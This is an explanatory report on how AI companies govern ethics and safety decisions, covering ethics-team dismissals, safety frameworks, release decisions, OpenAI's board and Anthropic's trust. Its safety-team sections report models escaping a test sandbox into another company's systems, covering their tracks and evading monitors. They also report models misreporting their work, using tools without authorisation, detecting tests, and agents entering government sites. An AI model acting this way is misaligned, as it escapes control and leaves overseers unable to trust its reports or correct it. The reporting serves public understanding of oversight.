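Bringing back the 2018 list would not fully solve this problem. The list covered technology whose *principal* purpose or implementation was to injure people, so it would not cover a model that mostly writes software and summarises documents. Google's 2018 reviewers were also supposed to consider how easy a technology was to adapt to a harmful use. General-purpose models are nearly always easy to adapt, so that test alone won't separate a good contract from a bad one.

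Reviewers could instead judge each military use as it comes up. Turner drafted a scheme for a company facing a demand to allow all lawful uses. The company would ask for the legal memoranda justifying the intended uses, and could then decline some of those uses. An advisory body of seven senior staff could delay a deal by up to ten days, and a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose whether executives had overruled it. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate the draft, but Turner never received an evaluation. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused the terms. Google would then have had to choose between keeping its reviewers' access to information and getting the contract.

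### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Responsible-AI teams also do research and advise on products, often without the power to approve or reject them. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led one such team, Ethical AI, at Google. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the energy use of large language models, the biases these models pick up, and the difficulty of checking enormous sets of training text.

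Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take Google employees' names off it. She asked who had reviewed it and how, and said that if Google didn't meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. On 2 December, Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, said that reviewers needed two weeks but received the paper a day before its deadline, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google often approved papers at shorter notice. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

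Mitchell then used a script to search her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. By then it had put Marian Croak, an executive, in charge of a reorganised responsible-AI group.

Google said that Gebru had resigned and that Mitchell had broken security rules, and outsiders can't fully check either account. But in both versions, managers decided what ethics researchers could publish, and Gebru could not find out why they had objected. The paper appeared in March 2021 and became one of the best-known critiques of language models. The two women's considerable influence on outside debate did not protect their jobs.

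### Closures at Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which had about 30 members in 2020, helped designers and engineers apply the company's principles to products. The newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft cut the team to around seven in October 2022 and closed it in March 2023, while laying off 10,000 people across the company. At the time of the first cut, a senior manager told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

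Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said it was still investing in the field. Former members of the closed team told Platformer that product staff often read the office's principles and didn't know how to apply them, and that the team's job had been to show them how. If that is right, the closure left Microsoft with fewer people to help product staff apply the principles. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, placed these cuts in the context of a race between Microsoft and Google to dominate AI.

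Meta split up its responsible-AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to the group that builds generative AI products, and others moved to the AI infrastructure group. The company said they would continue to work on responsible development. This arrangement can make sense because a reviewer who sits with the engineers may hear about a problem months earlier. But a reviewer in a product group reports to a manager who has a launch date to meet, and the company no longer has one team that can compare problems across products.

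### What the companies have now

Google has moved its ethics review closer to ordinary compliance work. Its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) described moving Responsible Innovation, the team that ran the reviews, into a company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google had also set up specialised committees for Cloud and Health, and in 2022 it added a review process for consumer hardware, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*.

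By 2025, Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* described the company's process mainly as a set of launch requirements. For example, a product that generates video or audio must include a reliable way to mark its output as AI-generated. According to the report, teams test their products and fix problems, then executives review the results and decide whether to launch.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the current arrangement. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind decides whether to release models. Central experts and several other forums review the applications that Google builds with them. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the parent company's board, only makes recommendations, which cover the long-term risks and opportunities of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can).

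Google probably reviews far more launches this way than its committees could have handled in 2018. But a launch review usually assumes that the company wants the product and checks whether the safeguards are good enough, while the 2018 reviewers could ask whether Google should do the work at all. The ethics review before the drone-swarm withdrawal suggests that someone at Google could still ask that in 2026, although the report's account of governance covers models and applications but not customer contracts.

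Microsoft's central office and its sensitive-uses review have outlasted the Ethics and Society team, and in 2026 Frimpong still considered the company's formal review structures comparatively well developed. Meta has moved further towards automation, and NPR reported in 2025 that it planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, while people would still review new or complicated problems. This would free reviewers from routine cases, but it depends on product teams describing their own risks accurately.

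### What ethics staff say about their work

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Much of the work they described was reactive, and it often began after bad publicity. Some did it on top of their normal jobs, and their companies measured performance in ways that gave little credit for preventing harm. The practitioners wanted to join projects earlier, with clear responsibilities and support from senior managers.

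*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Ali and colleagues, draws on interviews with about two dozen technology workers, most of whom were employed to get ethics into products. The workers described three obstacles: companies organised work around launches, ethics was hard to express in the metrics that managers rewarded, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on. People who raised problems therefore took a personal risk, which was greater for those from marginalised groups. The closures at Microsoft and Meta fit the third obstacle, because even when a company keeps most of the staff, they have to work out again whom to persuade.

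*It's about Power* (Widder et al., 2023) studied software engineers in general, drawing on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews across five continents. Their concerns ranged from small bugs to military work and the existence of whole industries. Many could identify a problem but had no power to fix it, and some couldn't risk losing their jobs. More ethics training would therefore do little for them, and the paper suggests helping engineers build collective power instead.

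Ethics staff and engineers in these studies often saw product managers as the people they had to convince. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, which drew on 25 interviews and a survey of 303 people, found that product managers felt less powerful than this and saw themselves as upholding standards set higher up. They could check their own team's work or protect private data without asking anyone, but an audit or a delayed launch generally needed backing from above. Commitment from leaders and company principles were associated with some responsible practices being up to 14 times more likely, although the survey relied on self-reported behaviour and can't show cause.

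These studies recruit people who are willing to talk, so their samples can't show how often reviewers win. They provide better evidence of why reviewers lose, and their findings on this are largely consistent.

Frimpong groups similar problems under the term "ethics suppression", listing shorter schedules, weak routes for taking a concern higher, and responsibility divided among legal, policy and engineering staff. The interviews support this description of daily work. But Frimpong uses only public documents, which are a poor guide to what reviewers achieve in private. Google publicly explained the drone-swarm withdrawal as a matter of focus, and Bloomberg learned of the ethics review only from internal records.

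## Safety teams and the decision to release a model

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release within weeks. It was more open about its reasons than Google had been about the drone contest, saying the model had done badly in safety tests. Safety teams run such tests, and a company's safety framework sets out what has to happen when the results are bad.

### From threshold to release

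In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections at each one, and be ready to pause if those protections weren't in place. OpenAI released its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework created a Preparedness team to assess catastrophic risks and a Safety Advisory Group to advise executives, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

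A capability threshold describes something a model could do that would make severe harm much more likely. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, places a model in the top tier for cyber offence if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

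OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests that approximate the dangerous ability. A low score can help rule the ability out, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it, so the company also considers attacks by human experts and longer tests by outside evaluators. It treats any one measurement as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may find better ways to draw them out after release. It has treated some models as over a threshold only because it couldn't rule that out.

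The staff then write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reads both. It judges how much risk would remain with the safeguards in place and recommends whether to release the model, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Executives can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

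OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, the company also needs safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed a threshold by looking at all the evidence together, so an executive who wants to release the model can argue about the tests, much as Google's executives can argue about benefits and harms. Unlike Google, OpenAI also has to write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail.

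### Who can stop a release

| Company | Who examines the evidence | Who decides | Who stands above them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Safety staff, who report on risks and safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust informed |
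| Google DeepMind | Safety staff, who prepare a case that the model is safe enough | A Launch Review forum | The AGI Futures Council, which only makes recommendations |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy. Co-founder Jared Kaplan took over the post in 2024.

None of these safety teams can stop a release by itself. They are more likely to hear about decisions in time, because they need access to a model to test it, but a fixed launch date can still leave them little time for testing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had given the Preparedness team about a week to test GPT-4o, and that the company had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for the team.

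In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

### Superalignment and the teams that followed

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

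In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), its best-known experiment, the team used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise the training of the much stronger GPT-4. The small model stood in for a person trying to supervise an AI more capable than they are. GPT-4 learned from the small model's flawed answers and still performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than its supervisor but below its own full ability. The result was promising, but the problem needed more experiments, which required chips.

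OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, so the team's share of all OpenAI's computing could be much less than 20%. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team was due 20, or 5 a year. If the company grew to use 200 units a year, those 5 would be only 2.5% of the total.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never received anything close to the promised 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike had both left earlier that month. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team within days of their departures and said it was integrating the members more deeply into its other research.

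Some caution about these claims is reasonable, because Fortune's sources were anonymous and Leike had just lost an argument. But OpenAI could have answered with figures, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, instead replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

OpenAI's Superalignment team had no say over releases, and other managers controlled the computing power it couldn't work without. The company had publicly promised the team a share of that computing power but gave it no way to enforce the promise.

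In October 2024, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI. In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had broken up Mission Alignment, a team of about seven people, and moved them to other jobs. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation.

The status of the Preparedness team is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that it had not disbanded the team, and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides seem to agree that different people are now responsible for different risks, and they disagree largely over whether that arrangement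 still counts as a team.

Safety staff still seemed to have some influence two months later, when OpenAI scrapped a flagship model on safety grounds and Jain, an executive, explained why.

### The first Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models broke out of the isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. FBC News' *OpenAI unveils Astra AI model with improved speed, new concerns* (2026) reported that the models tried to cover their tracks.

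OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused parts of the work on Astra in early August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety by 18 August.

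Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. The company found this capacity after its own models had attacked somebody. It used the capacity to monitor models, whereas the 20% promised to Superalignment was for research.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first time it had given any model that rating. It released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards. OpenAI at first limited access to businesses, so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI also warned that Astra sometimes tried to evade human monitoring.

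The framework clearly had some effect. A possible Critical rating slowed the work, and the confirmed rating came with conditions on the release. But OpenAI was rewriting the framework in the same weeks it had to apply it, and after the delay it released the most capable model it had ever made broadly available.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it was more deceptive in alignment tests and did worse on "scope authorization", OpenAI's term for staying within the task a user has approved (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It would continue without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

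Researchers raised these problems during internal testing. OpenAI's framework gave its executives the final decision, so the safety staff must have persuaded them or found them already willing. The company announced on 28 September that it wouldn't release the model. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Safety staff seem to have won this case on their judgment of the test results, probably without a formal threshold that forced the outcome. OpenAI's thresholds mostly measure what a model can do, such as help make a biological weapon, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it tended to behave. OpenAI also has risk tiers for loss of control, but it describes most of them as exploratory, and Jain compared the model with its predecessor instead of citing a tier.

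OpenAI had commercial reasons to release the model. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that the company could have announced the model there. OpenAI was also behind two competitors on Artificial Analysis's index of model intelligence, where GPT-6 Astra scored five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and trailed a new model from Meta (Willison, 2026).

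Other circumstances made it easier for OpenAI to postpone the release. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and the company had released two more GPT-6 models the week before. It was so short of computing power in September that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Because OpenAI couldn't serve all its existing customers, it had less to lose by postponing a product that would attract more.

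OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. On the day it shelved Astra, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that makes models better agents. This would involve safety staff long before the decision to release a model. But the proposal did not make their jobs more secure, and eleven days later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a disputed case.

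### What GPT-6.2 Astra had to do better

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the company reported that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool made these omissions much less common.

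GPT-6.1 had regressed from its predecessor and GPT-6.2 roughly matched that predecessor, so the bar for release appears to have been "no worse than the last model". This standard did stop a product, but it is relative. If each model is more capable than the last and equally inclined to deceive, the harm it could do still grows.

The test results were also harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings come from the system card, OpenAI's published safety report on the model, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). A model that behaves well because it has detected a test could pass without having improved. OpenAI released the model despite these findings.

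### How companies loosen their frameworks

A company can also avoid stopping a release by changing the rule that would require it to stop. OpenAI revised its rules in April 2025 so that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks in the world have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

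In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted them. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without proper ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

The argument for these clauses is that a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first. Suppose a rival's poorly guarded model creates 10 units of expected harm, and a similar release by OpenAI would add 2 more. OpenAI might reasonably decide that holding back would protect people very little and require it to give up a great deal. But five more developers could reason the same way and together add another 10 units. The least careful company would then in effect set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this,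 but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

Revisions can also remove duties without much notice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the April 2025 version no longer required safety tests of many fine-tuned models (versions given extra training for a particular purpose), and that OpenAI had left this off its list of changes. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, arguing that it could handle it better through usage rules and monitoring.

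Legal requirements have since brought part of that category back. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, and the framework briefly covers "harmful manipulation". California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. The developer may still weaken the framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, having to explain the change is likely to matter more than the fine.

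### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, contained the clearest promise in the industry: if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe, the company would pause training until its safeguards caught up. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it risked a catastrophe.

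The policy led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger security and filters to block help with biological weapons, because the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the policy's threshold for these protections. They cost money and annoyed some legitimate users, but Anthropic could add them without missing a release.

In February 2026, version 3 of the policy dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic instead promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new version also added regular public risk reports, outside review of some of them, and a published list of safety goals.

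Kaplan told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that a careful developer that stopped would let the least careful ones set the pace and could no longer do safety research on the best models. It had expected governments to make such policies law for everybody, but the United States hadn't done so at the national level. Some protections it had planned for later models also looked impossible for one company to achieve without government help.

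Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw the change as evidence that society wasn't prepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He liked the new reports but worried that, without fixed thresholds that trigger action, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

A pause that only Anthropic observed might well have done little to make the world safer. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to stop is worth having mainly because it holds when stopping is expensive. Critics had warned early about relying on such promises. In *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists thought these frameworks did more good than harm but found them underspecified and not cautious enough. It concluded that voluntary commitments could not replace public policy.

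The new condition is also hard for outsiders to check. In September 2026, Anthropic's best public model was five points ahead of OpenAI's on one index, but Anthropic's own executives decide whether that makes the company the leader and whether the risk is significant.

### Whether competition always wins

Frimpong's thesis about ethics suppression fits OpenAI's Superalignment team and the end of Anthropic's pause commitment well. Both companies made demanding safety promises and abandoned them when keeping them conflicted with competing against other AI developers.

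Competition does not always override safety concerns. OpenAI was trailing its rivals and had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, but gave up the launch after its own researchers objected. Anthropic had also restricted access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, before OpenAI limited the first Astra.

A weaker version of the claim still holds. In 2026 OpenAI gave up only weeks, and it had a similar model on sale the whole time. Safety also partly matched its commercial interest. Businesses are unlikely to trust an agent that misreports its own work and uses tools without permission, so GPT-6.1 Astra might have been a bad product even for a company that cared only about sales. OpenAI was also under outside pressure after a summer of security incidents, with a White House meeting on AI the next day. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that behaved well in daily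 use, but that could help someone start a pandemic, while a rival was about to release its equivalent.

OpenAI doesn't seem to expect that it could hold out alone for long. Altman told staff in September that he wanted to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarised the company's later proposal, in which OpenAI said its pause in training and testing put it at a competitive disadvantage and asked for rules that would bind every developer at agreed thresholds. OpenAI wanted the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but didn't specify the threshold or what a company would have to show to pass.

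## Boards, trusts and nonprofit control

A board of directors can replace the executives who decide whether to release a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each tried to use this power to protect an ethical aim, by giving board seats, special shares or contractual rights to people who would not put profit first. Such a structure can give these people real authority over decisions, but somebody usually keeps the power to change the structure, and people with no vote may be able to defeat it.

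### Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a capped return. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and OpenAI warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft later committed about $13 billion without getting a seat on the board.

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They gave no examples at the time. Toner later said that Altman had misinformed the board about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

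The board had the right to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make the company carry on without him. Microsoft, which heard the news just before the public did, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

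Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, attributes his return to the staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Of the four directors who had voted against Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman gave up his seat and accepted an outside review, then rejoined the board when the review ended in March 2024. The reviewers found that trust had broken down between him and the old board, but that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal. That finding makes the crisis a poor example of a simple contest between safety and profit.

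OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. The company was arranging a deal, at a valuation of $86 billion, that would let them sell some of their shares, and the deal would probably have failed if the company had collapsed. Many of those who signed may have cared more about their colleagues or about the board's refusal to explain itself. Whatever their motives, they used their leverage against the board, whose job was to restrain the company. Google staff had used the same kind of leverage in 2018 to get their company out of Project Maven. Employees who can cripple a company by leaving can protect a chief executive as easily as challenge one, and they have more reason to protect one when much of their wealth is in the company's shares.

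The directors' power to fire the chief executive was also a crude tool. Using it threatened everyone's job over a complaint that no outsider could check. A power to hold back a single product would have put much less at risk.

### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge the plan, because they enforce the laws that keep charitable assets in charitable use. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

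OpenAI completed this recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, removing the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation controls the company through a right to appoint and remove its directors, which doesn't depend on the size of the Foundation's stake.

The attorneys general attached conditions that require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security issues. This is stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance its mission with shareholders' profits. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

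Another condition kept the Safety and Security Committee inside the Foundation. OpenAI had set up the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, though he left it that September. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a model's release, even when the company's own rules would allow it. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings but can't serve on the board.

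The committee's power to stop a release is much better suited to a dispute over one model than the power to fire the chief executive, which the old board used in 2023. If the committee stopped a release, employees would keep their jobs, their shares and their chief executive, so they would have less reason to revolt.

It isn't publicly known whether the committee has ever stopped anything. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had halted or changed a release, citing confidentiality. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, public accounts attributed the decision to its researchers and executives. The committee may have settled matters quietly before they became disputes, or it may never have objected to a release that executives wanted.

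The Foundation's independence from the company is also limited. When the recapitalisation closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so on most subjects the Foundation's directors were supervising themselves.

OpenAI's executives can't cancel the conditions on their own, because the attorneys general could take the company to court, but the executives could ask for easier terms. An observer quoted by Fortune (2026) in June expected them to try if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, adding that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". Both attorneys general are elected, and their successors might be more willing to agree.

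### Anthropic's Trust and its special share

Anthropic's founders, several of whom had left OpenAI, made the company a public benefit corporation and then added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by lawyers who worked on the trust, describes it as based on a special class of shares that let the trustees elect an increasing number of directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the increase depended on dates and on how much money the company had raised.

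Anthropic added further classes of shares when it went public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described the share structure.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
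| F | An entity owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of most directors | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that shareholders elect three of Anthropic's seven directors in a general vote and the Trust elects the other four. If every public shareholder opposed the founders, the founders would still win all three general seats by 50.1% to 49.9%. The Trust's four directors could outvote those three if the founders opposed the trustees.

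The Trust does not fully control one of its four seats. When the trustees fill that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The trustees therefore control three seats outright, as many as the general vote does. In a serious dispute, employees could decide who fills the seventh seat, and therefore which group has a majority. This gives Anthropic's staff a formal role in the kind of conflict that OpenAI went through.

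The Trust took years to appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis, and Anthropic said that Trust-appointed directors were now a majority. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, examined whether Anthropic had kept its promise of a Trust-elected majority and concluded with a qualified yes. By late October the board had six members and an empty seat. If that seat belonged to the Trust, its directors made up only half of the serving members.

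Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. This protects them from executives who might want friendlier trustees, but also makes it hard for anyone outside the group to replace a weak one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four serving in October: Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. None of them made his name in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the Trust looked like a body for general good governance rather than AI safety.

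*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors, or replace them and hope that the new ones acted in time. The trustees don't appear to have forced such a confrontation. Anthropic's rules required the board to consult them before changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, but in February 2026 the company still dropped its commitment to pause. The trustees may simply have agreed with its reasons. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms that month isn't good evidence of the Trust's influence, since Dario Amodei, the chief executive, led it.

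### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. It described the Trust as an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. The provision is a sensible precaution for an untested design, especially one whose trustees appoint each other, but it also lets investors change the Trust if the trustees' decisions cost them money.

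*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked, and criticized the secrecy of its exact terms. Some of those terms later became known. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, one of the two ways to amend the Trust's provisions required 75% of a defined part of the voting power until November 2025. In June 2026, Fortune still wrote that investors could end the Trust by a supermajority.

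The stock-market listing appears to have made the company's own founders and employees the people best placed to overrule the trustees who oversee it. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as allowing the two groups, acting together, to overrule the Trust. Outside shareholders are probably less of a threat to the trustees than before, because they can't win a general vote while the founders' share lasts.

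The balance of power could change as founders leave. If most of the remaining founders can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. If the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days, the share disappears. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees could eventually become the strongest single force in the company.

### What the stock market adds

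Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued to the Associated Press that Twitter's directors would have had to accept Elon Musk's offer because the price was so high, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run the site. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, he explained, its directors could have taken that objection into account.

A company may be allowed to refuse money without being required to. Experts quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, thought Anthropic had wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

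Delaware law lets shareholders sue if the directors of a public benefit corporation fail to balance its public purpose with profit, and Anthropic's listing made it much easier to qualify. At a private company, the people suing must own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, they need only the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth. When Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 2% stake was worth $30 billion, so the threshold became $2 million, or about 24,000 shares. A group of worried small investors could together own that much. They would still struggle to win, because courts defer heavily to well-informed directors with no personal stake in a decision. People harmed by a model could not bring this kind of case unless they also owned shares.

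Investors may also lose patience. Anthropic expects to spend billions in its first years as a listed company, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggested that investors test whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority if Anthropic missed a revenue target. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could probably afford a delay, but its share price would fall long before it ran out of money. Employees who hold those shares might then vote on one of the Trust's directors.

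Amazon and Google own about 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic in shares that don't carry ordinary votes. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers also have contractual rights, such as conditions on when it can draw financing and remedies if it doesn't pay its rent. No supplier is known to have used these rights to influence a safety decision. But Microsoft's job offer did a great deal to defeat OpenAI's directors in 2023, even though Microsoft had no vote on the board.

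### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

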